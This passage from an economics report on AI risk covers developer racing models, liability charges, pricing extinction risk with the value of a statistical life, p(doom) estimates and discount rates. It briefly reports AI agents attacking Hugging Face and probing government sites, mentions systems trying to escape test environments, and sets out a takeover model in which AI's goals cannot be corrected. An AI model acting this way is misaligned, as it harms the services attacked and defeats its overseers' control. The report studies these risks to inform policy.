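A developer that believes it is safer than its rival has even more reason to hurry. In the same example, a developer that believes its own system is 90 percent safe and its rival's is 88 percent safe would deploy even a system worth nothing, because going first avoids an expected $10 billion of extra disaster losses.

A loss that falls only on the leader doesn't cancel out. Tan proposes a liability backed by money that the developer posts before deployment, and finds that it must reach 2D to stop premature deployment when the winner takes everything. This is the two players' combined loss, and it includes the leader's own loss because that loss no longer restrains the leader. The calculation leaves out losses to everyone else, but the same algebra would add them. If the catastrophe in the running example cost the developer $1 trillion and others $5 trillion,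 the liability would have to be $6 trillion. Tan accepts that nobody could post 2D for a global catastrophe, and recommends collecting as much as is feasible.

The sum a developer must post depends on what triggers the forfeit. The equation behind the 2D result assumes that the developer loses the money only if the system fails. Elsewhere, Tan describes a forfeit for any developer that deploys without a safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. Because that forfeit is certain, it only has to equal the expected loss. In the running example, the developer would have to post $600 million instead of $6 trillion, and could easily do so.

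Sharing the prize would also slow the race, even in a model where shared loss has no effect. In the $500 billion example, guaranteeing the follower about 45 percent of the system's value would have the same effect as the full liability.

The cancelling depends on assuming that waiting does not improve safety, because the rival will deploy an equally dangerous system at the same moment. Fudenberg and Koh drop that assumption in a model where two firms adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Both firms risk losing all future profit whenever the more advanced system is ahead of safety research, so a leader that slows down lowers the risk for both.

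Of the two outcomes compared, racing and restraint, only racing is stable when the risk is low. At intermediate risk both are stable, so the outcome depends on what each developer expects the other to do. At high risk, all-out racing is no longer stable, because the leading developer gains from slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't. Whether the prospect of a shared catastrophe deters a race therefore depends on whether a developer that holds back reduces the danger or only changes who causes it.

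### What developers did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new policy the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, argued that restraint by one company wouldn't help if its rivals kept advancing.

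The policy fits the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that a leader takes more safety precautions when its lead is larger. Kaplan's argument goes further than the newer models support, though. UChicago Harris reports that rivals should slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution. In Gan's scenario, if one of three labs nearly stops capability research, the others cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent of computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That reduction is about a quarter of what the same rule would achieve if it bound all three labs.

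Both Anthropic and OpenAI then paused some work without waiting for other developers. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI stopped training its latest models again and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026).

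These pauses are hard to reconcile with a race in which any delay means losing. They fit better with a contest in which a short delay only slightly lowers a developer's chance of winning. With Gan's figures, a two-week delay lowers one lab's chance of winning against two equal rivals from 33.3 to about 32.6 percent, a small loss in exchange for avoiding another break-in. The pauses also count against Tan's prediction that smaller disasters won't slow developers down, at least over a few weeks.

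But the pauses are weak evidence that developers will give up much speed for the public's sake. OpenAI's August pause was short, whereas Gan's common rule would delay the labs by more than four years. The attack on Hugging Face had also exposed OpenAI to lawsuits, regulators and lost customers, and private losses like these restrain a developer even in Tan's model.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities, and Fudenberg and Koh report that the heads of several rival companies supported him. Such calls are consistent with self-interest. Bueno de Mesquita points out in the UChicago Harris account that firms may want common rules because such rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with competitors.

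### When competition favours safety

Rivalry can improve safety when customers notice failures and can switch providers, as in Tsoy's model of travel agencies and their chatbots. It can also make firms delay deployment. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each deploy now or test first and deploy later. The firms use similar technology, so one firm's deployment helps to show whether the other's system is safe. Each may therefore wait and let its rival take the risk. As the chance that the technology is unsafe rises, the outcome in the model changes from premature deployment to too little deployment, and then to a range where no firm deploys early whether or not they compete.

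Choi and colleagues also work out how much liability a single developer should bear. The ratio of the harm it doesn't pay for to the harm it does should equal the ratio of the benefit it gives others to its own profit. If the deployment in the running example gives outsiders $2 billion of benefits on top of the developer's $10 billion profit, the ratio is 0.2, and the developer should be liable for about $4.2 trillion of the $5 trillion loss. With two firms, the same rule corrects what they would choose jointly, but each can still gain by going first, so policy would also have to reduce the advantage of being first or make the firms' systems less alike.

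Holding careless developers liable can make safety a competitive advantage. If launching first hardly matters, a developer that tests can charge up to $50 million less in total than a careless rival and still earn as much, provided it can pay any damages in full. It loses this advantage if testing delays its launch enough to shift more than $50 million of profit to the rival.

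## Estimating the expected harm in money

The charges discussed so far all depend on an estimate of the expected harm. The $500 million for the compensable catastrophe in the running example was easy to calculate because the loss was already a sum of money. Extinction is harder to price because the main harm is deaths, so a government first has to put a money value on lives.

### The value of a statistical life

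Governments already put a money value on preventing deaths when they write rules for roads, workplaces and air pollution. They use the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the amount people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, divided by the size of that reduction. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a page from the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives an example. Suppose 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to lower their risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die that year, so their VSL is $10 million.

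Researchers estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL) mainly by asking people in surveys what they would pay for a smaller risk of death, or by comparing wages in jobs that are similar except for their death rates. If workers earn an extra $1,000 a year in a job that adds 1 in 10,000 to their yearly risk of death, their VSL is $10 million.

The US Department of Transportation uses a VSL of $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, because prices and incomes have risen. These official figures are less reliable than they look. The EPA (2024) acknowledges that the studies behind its own VSL are dated and may reflect old preferences about risk and income. Politics can also change the VSL. According to the American Thoracic Society's podcast *How Much Is A Life Worth?*, the EPA stopped counting lost lives in its air pollution decisions in January 2026, "essentially dropping it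 to zero". A charge on AI developers that used an official VSL could disappear in the same way.

The VSL only works for small risks. It measures the value of reducing someone's risk of death "by a little bit", usually around 1 in 10,000, as Alan Krupnick explains in Resources for the Future's *Rethinking the Value of a Statistical Life*. Someone who would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death has a VSL of $10 million. By that figure, they would pay $5 million to avoid a 1 in 2 risk, but few people have $5 million. Most people also wouldn't agree to die for $10 million. As the risk grows, the VSL increasingly overstates what people can pay to avoid it and understates the compensation they would demand to accept it.

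### A price for extinction

To price the 1 in 1,000,000 chance of extinction in the running example, suppose the average VSL for the world is $2 million. This is an assumption, set well below the American figure because most people have much lower incomes and can pay less for safety. The expected loss is then:

8 billion people × $2 million × 1/1,000,000 = $16 billion

At $10 million a life, the expected loss is $80 billion. A lower value for poorer people's lives reflects what they can pay, not how much their lives matter. A government that objects to valuing lives by income could use one figure for everyone.

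Adding the $500 million for the compensable catastrophe brings the external cost to $16.5 billion, compared with a profit of $10 billion. A developer that had to pay the whole cost would cancel the deployment. Canceling would be right even if the system also gave outsiders $2 billion of benefits.

If the $200 million round of testing halved the chance of extinction as well as the chance of the catastrophe, the charge would fall to $8.25 billion and the developer would keep $1.55 billion. The full charge would therefore make deployment profitable only with the testing. If each life were valued at $10 million, deployment would be unprofitable even with the testing.

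Each person's risk in this example is small enough for the VSL to apply. A one-in-a-million chance of death costs each person $2, while the developer's profit is $1.25 per person. But 10,000 such deployments would expose each person to a total risk of about 1 percent, far larger than the risks in most VSL studies.

The calculation also treats a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies as equal to 8,000 separate deaths. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, makes the same kind of assumption in his work on AI, though he acknowledges in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) that many people would consider the extinction risk worse. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, give an evolutionary reason for this instinct: a population can replace individuals who die only if others survive to have children.

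Another problem is consent, since workers in the wage studies accept danger in return for extra pay. Waisman (2026) points out in *At Risk with No Benefit* that environmental risks tend to fall on people who gain nothing from the activity, and this could be true of most people an AI deployment endangers. People usually demand more to accept a risk than they would pay to avoid it, so $16 billion may be too low as compensation even if the VSL is correct.

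### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Economists can use the same values to estimate how much a society should spend on safety. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the COVID pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

In his model, a typical person has income y. They spend x on reducing the risk and consume the rest, c. At the end of a period of about ten years, humanity goes extinct with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. The person chooses x to maximize:

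u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) · βV

Here u(c) is wellbeing from consumption now, V is the wellbeing from the rest of their life, and β discounts it because it comes later. At the best level of spending, the last dollar does as much good in reducing the risk as it would if the person consumed it:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) · βV

The left side is the extra wellbeing from one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the drop in risk from one more dollar of safety, multiplied by the value of surviving. Jones rearranges this equation to find s, the share of income that should go to safety:

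s/(1 − s) = η × δ × βV/(u′(c)c)

The three terms on the right are:

- **Effectiveness, η:** the percentage fall in the risk when safety spending rises by 1 percent. Jones suggests at least 0.01.
- **Risk, δ:** the chance of extinction, which he puts at 1 percent.
- **Value of life:** the value of the person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. With a VSL of $10 million and consumption of $56,000 a year, this is about 180.

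Multiplying the three gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8 percent of GDP.

Jones's baseline then assumes that spending can remove at most half of the 1 percent risk, and that spending one full year's GDP would remove half of that removable portion. The best policy in the model is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. The table shows how this result changes when he alters one assumption at a time.

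| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% | 0.93% |

Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs, including initial risks between 0 and 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. In about a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was very low, spending did little to reduce it, or both. In the baseline case, for example, optimal spending drops to zero if the initial risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent.

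These percentages appear too high by Jones's own valuation of life. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP would lower the chance of extinction from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, but the spending would cost each person $56,000 of consumption. The March 2025 version of the paper gets a positive figure because its formula measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts the cost of a ten-year programme as if it lasted one year.

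Counting all ten years of cost reduces the rough estimate from 1.8 percent to about 0.18 percent and the baseline answer to zero. Larger risks would still justify heavy spending. With the correction, a 5 percent risk justifies spending 8.3 percent of GDP and a 10 percent risk justifies 15.8 percent, the same answers Jones gives for risks a tenth as large.

A simpler test doesn't rely on the model's assumptions about how well safety spending works. If extinction would cost $16 quadrillion (8 billion lives at $2 million each), spending $1 billion on safety is worthwhile whenever it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 16 million. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020. When spending is that low, the first extra dollars could reduce risk much more than Jones's formula assumes. All of his percentages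 are harder to defend than his looser claim, quoted in Quality Digest, that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

### How much risk to accept for faster growth

Jones's 2025 paper assumes that developers will build advanced AI anyway. *The A.I. Dilemma* asks whether they should. Suppose AI raises economic growth from 2 to 10 percent a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. The highest risk worth taking is:

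δ* = 1 − (expected wellbeing without AI) / (wellbeing with AI if humanity survives)

The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists call this the curvature of utility and measure it with a number, γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. When γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and wellbeing has a ceiling.

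Jones sets the wellbeing of the dead at 0. At γ = 2, the average American's wellbeing is 6 on his figures, and the upper limit is 7. Even infinite wealth would therefore raise the average American's wellbeing by only a sixth, while extinction would reduce it to 0.

This ceiling doesn't limit the value of longer lives, so Jones finds that a much larger risk is worth taking if AI also halves the death rate, which would lengthen lives from 100 years to 200. Growiec and Prettner ask the same question with growth of 30 percent a year and a discount rate of 3 percent.

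| Curvature | Jones: faster growth | Jones: faster growth and longer lives | Growiec and Prettner: faster growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 45% |
| 1.5 | not given | not given | 0.28% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | not given |

At a curvature of 2, the two models differ by a factor of several thousand, mainly because they use very different values for a year of life. Jones sets it at six times a year's consumption, to match the VSL. Growiec and Prettner set wellbeing to zero at bare subsistence, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount. At that curvature, a year of life is then worth about 47,000 times a year's consumption, or nearly $2 billion for an average American. If people consumed 47 times the subsistence amount, the same formula would allow a risk of about 1.2 percent instead of 0.001 percent.

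Jones's thresholds are therefore easier to reconcile with how people treat ordinary risks, but his results can still change abruptly. In a simpler version of his model with a curvature of 1, each year of using AI adds 10 percent growth and carries a risk of extinction. Raising that yearly risk from 1 to 2 percent changes the best choice from using AI for 40 years to never using it. The 40 years of use would raise consumption 55-fold, with a 1 in 3 chance of extinction.

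None of these thresholds justifies the deployment in the running example, even though its extinction risk is far below almost all of them. The thresholds apply to a technology that makes everyone several times richer, whereas this deployment would earn a profit of $10 billion.

### Losses without an upper limit

Multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding the results gives a usable answer only if the total is finite. In a 2009 paper about climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman published what he called the dismal theorem. The theorem shows that under certain conditions the expected benefit of protecting against disaster has no upper limit.

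In a simplified example with a curvature of 2, halving people's consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable to them. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a disaster cuts consumption to a half, a 1 in 2,000 chance that it cuts it to a quarter, and a 1 in 4,000 chance that it cuts it to an eighth. Each step halves the probability but quadruples the value of a dollar, so the expected value of a dollar saved for these disasters doubles, from 0.004 of a dollar today to 0.008 and then 0.016. If the pattern continues, the sum of these values has no limit.

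If each step instead made the disaster eight times rarer, the values would be 0.004, 0.002, 0.001 and so on, and the sum would approach 0.008. Statisticians call the first pattern a fat tail, because the probability of extreme outcomes falls too slowly for them to be ignored. Weitzman argued that fat tails arise naturally when people have little data, because they are unsure how widely the outcomes vary.

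William Nordhaus, another economist known for his work on climate change, replied that the theorem needs two special assumptions, that the tail is fat enough and that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Together, these assumptions imply that society should pay any price to remove even a tiny chance of total ruin, such as an asteroid strike, but no society behaves that way.

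Using a VSL avoids the infinity by capping the loss. In the running example, extinction can't cost the living more than $16 quadrillion, so a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of it can't cost more than $16 billion. Weitzman considered a similar cap, but the result then depends heavily on where one sets it. Nordhaus's objection is a good reason to reject an infinite price, but it doesn't help a government choose between a cap of $16 quadrillion and one of $80 quadrillion, or estimate how likely the loss is.

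### The weakest input is the probability

Insurers can build loss scenarios for recoverable disasters from past events, but extinction has no past cases, so most estimates of its probability come from asking people. The medians of 5 and 10 percent mentioned earlier come from a survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues (2024). The median was 5 percent when the question asked about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from future AI advances in general. It was 10 percent when the question asked only about cases where humans fail to control AI, even though that wording covers fewer ways the disaster could happen. Different researchers answered each wording, so no individual had to notice the inconsistency.

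Other estimates vary far more. Growiec and Prettner collect estimates of "p(doom)", the usual nickname for the probability that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad:

| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | below 0.01% |
| "Superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting | 0.38% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher | 20% |
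| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | 50% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI safety writer | above 95% |

The highest estimate is about 10,000 times the lowest. By comparison, the VSLs in this section range from $2 million to $14.2 million, a factor of about seven.

Older estimates for AI alone fall between these extremes. *Existential Risk from Transformative AI* (Growiec, 2024) reports that respondents to a 2008 survey at an Oxford conference put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 19 percent, with 5 percentage points from AI. The philosopher Toby Ord later put AI's share at about 10 percentage points. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the figure for AI was about 3 percentage points in March 2026. The site's scoring can't correct optimism on this question, because forecasters who underestimate the risk can't be penalized after extinction.

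Breaking the probability into steps makes disagreements easier to see. Growiec and Prettner use four: AI becomes able to do all economically valuable work (p₁), it takes over the main decisions (p₂), and its goals conflict with human survival from the start (p₃), or they fit at first but nobody can correct them when they later go wrong (p₄). The total is:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Someone who gives every step a probability of one half gets a total of 19 percent. Another person who is certain that such AI will arrive but gives a takeover only a 30 percent chance can get about the same total, and the two would probably spend a safety budget differently. These component probabilities are illustrative, since Growiec and Prettner know of no survey that has asked experts for them.

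Setting a charge also requires an estimate of the risk from one deployment, whereas most surveys cover AI as a whole. If the total risk is 5 percent and comes equally from 1,000 deployments, each adds about 1 in 20,000, and at $2 million a life the extinction part of the charge is $800 billion. If it comes equally from 100,000 deployments, each adds about 1 in 2 million, and that part of the charge is $8 billion. No survey can settle which number of deployments is closer to the truth. Evidence about the particular system, such as whether it tries to escape its test environment, would be more useful.

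A tenfold error in either direction changes the decision in the running example or makes the charge absurdly large. The profit column below subtracts both the extinction loss and the $500 million for the catastrophe.

| Chance of extinction | Extinction loss at $2 million a life | Extinction loss at $10 million a life | Profit after the charge, at $2 million a life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | $1.6 billion | $8 billion | $7.9 billion |
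| 1 in 1 million | $16 billion | $80 billion | −$6.5 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $160 billion | $800 billion | −$150.5 billion |

In this example, underestimating the risk costs society more than overestimating it. If the true chance is 1 in 10 million and the government charges for 1 in 100,000, the developer cancels and society loses an expected net gain of $7.9 billion. If the true chance is 1 in 100,000 and the government charges for 1 in 10 million, the developer deploys and society accepts an expected net loss of $150.5 billion.

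For this reason, a government that can't choose between estimates should average them instead of taking the middle one. If it considers all three probabilities in the table equally likely, the average is about 1 in 270,000 and the expected extinction loss is $59 billion, nearly four times the middle figure. But the highest estimate dominates the average, so a government should examine the evidence for that estimate most closely.

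### What future generations add

The $16 billion counts only people alive today. In his 2025 model, Jones shows how to add one future generation as large as the present one. He values each of their lives at twice the average remaining life today, because a newborn has about twice as many years left as a 40-year-old. This triples the value of survival, which would raise the expected loss from extinction in the running example to $48 billion. The best spending in Jones's baseline rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP, although both figures have the same problem with counting ten years of cost.

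Counting future generations can make the harm to the present one a small share of the total. If 8 trillion people could live in the future, and each life were worth $2 million today, a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of losing them all would add $16 trillion to the expected harm. That is 16 times what the developer is worth, though a person-affecting view would add nothing for these lives.

Giving future people more weight can strengthen or weaken the case for caution. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones considers AI that brings unlimited consumption and assumes a curvature of 2. When he gives the future more weight, the highest acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI leaves lifespans unchanged. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 percent, because future people would also live longer. Part of this increase comes from assuming that birth rates stay the same, so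 that longer lives keep adding to the population.

A government can often avoid this dispute. Growiec argues that protecting people alive today is reason enough to act if the danger is close and large enough. In the running example, the expected loss of $16 billion to people alive today already exceeds the profit. Counting future people would change the decision only if the risk were lower. At a risk of 1 in 10 million, the expected loss to people alive today is $1.6 billion and the deployment looks worthwhile, but including 8 trillion future lives would add $1.6 trillion to the loss and make the deployment not worthwhile. How much of that sum should count today depends on the discount rate, since most of those people would live centuries from now.

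## Choosing a discount rate

The running example puts the expected loss from extinction at $16 billion, assuming that extinction would immediately follow deployment. But an AI system might spread through the economy for years before it did serious harm. If the harm would come 20 years later, the government has to weigh it against a profit that the developer collects now. Its decision depends on the discount rate, and a difference of one or two percentage points can reverse it.

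### The Ramsey rule

Economists usually start from a formula named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey, who laid its foundations in 1928. Suppose society gives up one dollar of consumption today and gets 1 + r dollars next year. The trade breaks even when the wellbeing lost today equals the wellbeing gained next year:

u′(c₀) = (1 + r) · u′(c₁)/(1 + ρ)

Here u′(c₀) is the wellbeing from one more dollar today and u′(c₁) is the wellbeing from one more dollar next year. The pure rate of time preference, ρ, discounts next year's wellbeing simply because it comes later. Suppose consumption grows at a rate g, and the curvature of utility (the number that Jones calls γ) is θ. An extra dollar then loses value each year by a factor of (1 + g)^θ, so:

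1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^θ

When the rates are small, this is close to the usual form of the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + θg

The rule gives two reasons to discount. People may care less about later wellbeing, and people in the future will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will do less for them. The table shows the $10 billion profit minus the present value of a $16 billion loss 20 years from now, at four discount rates.

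| Rate | One way to get it | Loss counted today | Profit minus loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | ρ = 0, θ = 1, g = 2% | $10.8 billion | −$0.8 billion |
| 5% | ρ = 1%, θ = 2, g = 2% | $6.0 billion | $4.0 billion |
| 7% | ρ = 1%, θ = 2, g = 3% | $4.1 billion | $5.9 billion |
| 20% | ρ = 0, θ = 2, g = 10% | $0.4 billion | $9.6 billion |

The developer should cancel at a discount rate of 2 percent and deploy at 5 percent. The break-even rate is about 2.4 percent. Adding the $500 million for the compensable catastrophe, also 20 years away, would raise the break-even rate to only 2.5 percent.

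The last row uses the growth rate that Jones considers for advanced AI. The Ramsey rule sets a higher discount rate when growth is faster, so if AI makes people richer that quickly, the rule discounts the loss to almost nothing, even though just as many people would die.

### Why lives may need a different rate

The rule includes θg because a dollar is worth less to a richer person. The same isn't true of a year of life, so there is a case for leaving θg out when the loss consists of deaths.

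HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), the manual that British departments must follow when they appraise spending, used to discount most projects at 3.5 percent but health at 1.5 percent. The health rate was two percentage points lower because it left out the allowance for rising consumption.

In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, a report commissioned by HM Treasury (Britain's finance ministry), Freeman and Groom (2026) recommend a different method with much the same result. Officials would put a money value on health in each future year, let that value rise as people get richer, and discount it at the ordinary rate of 3.5 percent. If the value rises by 2 percent a year, this turns the $16 billion loss into $11.9 billion, the same as discounting a fixed value at 1.5 percent.

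An official who uses the ordinary rate but forgets to raise the value of life will therefore undercount the harm. At 3 percent, the rate Britain adopted in 2026, a fixed $16 billion loss is worth $8.9 billion today and the deployment looks worthwhile. If the value of life rises by 2 percent a year, the loss is worth $13.2 billion and the developer should cancel the deployment.

The correction is even larger when growth is fast. With 10 percent growth, incomes would be 6.7 times as high after 20 years. If the value of a statistical life rose in step with incomes, the loss in the last row of the table would be $2.8 billion instead of $0.4 billion. With a curvature of 2, the value of a life could rise much faster, roughly with the square of consumption. Rich people's wellbeing would be near its ceiling, so each life would hold about as much wellbeing as before, but an extra dollar would add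 far less. The loss would then stay close to $16 billion. Freeman and Groom want better estimates of how the value of health responds to income. For AI, that estimate could matter as much as the discount rate.

### The paradox of doom

People also discount the future because they might not be there to enjoy it. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) separates each person's yearly chance of dying, m, from humanity's yearly chance of going extinct, M (the extinction hazard). Its model leaves out every other reason for impatience.

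A selfish person enjoys consumption in a future year only if both they and humanity are still alive, so their discount rate is about m + M. For a person who cares about their descendants as much as themselves, the discount rate is M alone if births replace deaths and the family stays the same size.

Suppose m is 1 percent and M is 0.1 percent. The selfish person discounts at about 1.1 percent and the dynasty at 0.1 percent. If both then learn that M is actually 1 percent, their rates rise to about 2 percent and 1 percent, because having children protects a family line against one person's death but not against everyone's. A rate based on the survival of a person's genes falls between the two, because a child carries only half of each parent's genes.

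Paradoxically, fear of extinction makes people more impatient, and so less willing to pay for a safer future. HM Treasury has used the same logic in official guidance. It included an allowance for catastrophic risk in its discount rate and explained that a high value means society should consume more in the near term.

A small example shows the size of the effect. If a year of humanity's wellbeing counts as 1, and every year is equally good, the expected value of the future is:

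1/(ρ + M)

With ρ at 2 percent and M at 0.1 percent, the future is worth 47.6 years of present wellbeing. A measure that cuts this year's risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 1 percent of that, or 0.48 years. With M at 5 percent, the future is worth only 14.3 years, and the same cut saves 0.14 years. The measure saves less than a third as much in the more dangerous world because something else will probably kill everyone soon afterwards.

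The paradox depends on comparing cuts of the same number of percentage points. A measure that halves the hazard for one year is worth 0.36 years if the hazard starts at 5 percent, but only 0.02 years if it starts at 0.1 percent. Large risks may well be easier to cut by a whole percentage point than small ones, so a higher extinction risk doesn't always weaken the case for prevention.

Growiec and Prettner also make an exception for measures that people believe will lower the hazard for years to come, because they make the future more certain. In the example, permanently cutting the hazard from 5 percent to 4 percent is worth 2.4 years, about 17 times as much as cutting it for one year.

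A government can set a charge on AI developers too low if it treats the risk from the rest of the industry as fixed. Suppose other developers create a hazard of 5 percent a year. Humanity has a 36 percent chance of surviving the next 20 years, so the $16 billion loss falls to $5.7 billion before any other discounting, which makes the deployment seem worthwhile. A government that followed this method would charge each developer less as the industry became more dangerous. It can avoid this by leaving out of the discount rate any hazard it can reduce.

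### The time of perils

The figure of 0.14 years assumes that the 5 percent hazard never ends. If it lasts ten years and then falls to 0.1 percent, cutting this year's hazard by one percentage point is worth about 0.31 years, because anyone who survives the decade has a long future ahead. The table also shows the values with no pure time preference.

| Extinction hazard | Value of a one-point cut, ρ = 2% | Value of a one-point cut, ρ = 0 |
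|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year, permanently | 0.48 years | 10 years |
| 5% a year, permanently | 0.14 years | 0.20 years |
| 5% for ten years, then 0.1% | 0.31 years | 6.1 years |
| 5% for 100 years, then 0.1% | 0.14 years | 0.27 years |

The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a civilization has learned how to destroy itself but not yet how to avoid doing so. Toby Ord, who puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, also thinks that humanity is living through an unusually dangerous period. If so, the future could still be very valuable even though the risk today is high.

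The philosopher David Thorstad doubts this. *High risk, low reward* starts from a simple model by Ord in which every century has the same value v and the same extinction risk r. Surviving this century is worth v/r, which includes the value of this century and the expected value of all later ones. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by fr, so the cut is worth fr × v/r = fv. When the risk is higher, the same fractional cut raises the chance of survival by more, but the expected future is shorter, and the two effects cancel exactly. Cutting the risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century's value whether the risk is 20 percent or 2 percent.

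Even if the future keeps getting better, the pessimist's case for reducing risk remains weak, because the same proportional cut is worth less when risk is high. If successive centuries are worth v, 2v, 3v and so on, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v when the risk is 20 percent per century but 50v when it is 0.2 percent. Lasting measures also help less than one might expect. Cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth in every future century is worth only five-ninths of one century's value.

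Reducing risk is worth far more if we live in a time of perils, a period of high risk followed by much lower risk. Suppose the risk is 20 percent this century and 0.1 percent in every later one. A 10 percent cut this century is then worth 20v, or 200 times as much as in the simple model. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, the value drops to 2.8v. Thorstad concludes that people who believe the risk is high can defend the enormous value of reducing it only if they also show that the danger will soon pass, and he thinks the evidence that it will is weak.

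In 2020, Leopold Aschenbrenner offered an economic reason for optimism. A society may be advanced enough to destroy itself before it is rich enough to spend much on safety. As it gets richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less and survival matters more, so it spends more on safety. The risk rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) adds that faster progress shortens the time spent at each dangerous level of technology. For example, if a stage lasts 50 years and carries a 1 percent risk each year, humanity has a 61 percent chance of surviving it. If development goes twice as fast and the yearly risk stays the same, the chance of survival rises to 78 percent. If the yearly risk also doubles, the chance is 60 percent and the gain disappears.

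A later abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), claims more modestly that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero. If dangerous technology already exists, stopping all progress leaves people exposed to it indefinitely. That is a reasonable argument against a complete stop, but it doesn't show that a particular AI deployment should go ahead sooner.

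According to a *Summary* of his paper, Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for a time of perils, but he objects that Aschenbrenner's model makes consumption the source of the risk, whereas the most worrying risks probably come from technology. A commenter under *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* quotes Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, as objecting that the model assumes the whole world chooses safety policy together to maximize wellbeing. Competing developers and governments don't choose that way, so greater wealth might not lead to the spending that would end the dangerous period.

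### Rates close to zero

A high discount rate can make a future disaster look trivial, while a rate close to zero can exaggerate its importance. The previous estimate of $16 trillion for 8 trillion future lives used no discounting. If 100 million of those people are born each year for 80,000 years, and each life is valued at $2 million, a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of extinction has an expected cost of $200 million for each year of births.

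| Discount rate | Expected loss of future lives | Share from the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $4 billion | 99% |
| 2% | $10 billion | 86% |
| 0.1% | $200 billion | 10% |
| 0.01% | $2 trillion | 1% |
| 0 | $16 trillion | 0.1% |

With a 2 percent discount rate, most of the loss falls on people whom today's children might meet, while with a zero rate nearly all of it falls on people who would live thousands of years from now. The total at a zero rate depends on a guess about how long humanity could last. Doubling that guess to 160,000 years would double the total to $32 trillion but would not change the loss calculated at 2 percent.

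With no discounting, the $200 million round of testing would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by just 1 in 80 billion. Nobody could measure such a small change, so almost any precaution that someone could imagine helping would count as worthwhile. If the population also grows forever at a rate above the extinction hazard, the total expected value of future lives is infinite.

Economists had a similar dispute over climate change. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government used a time preference of 0.1 percent, a curvature of 1 and growth of 1.3 percent, for a discount rate of 1.4 percent. William Nordhaus used a time preference of 1.5 percent, a curvature of 2 and growth of about 2 percent, for a rate of about 5.5 percent. A loss of $1 trillion in 100 years is worth about $250 billion today at Stern's rate and $4.7 billion at Nordhaus's.

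Stern argued that a person's date of birth is no reason to count them for less. His 0.1 percent rate was an assumed annual chance of human extinction. Nordhaus thought that the discount rate should match how people save and invest, and that economists shouldn't impose their own ethics. His method shows what living people are willing to give up for the future, but future people have no say in the market.

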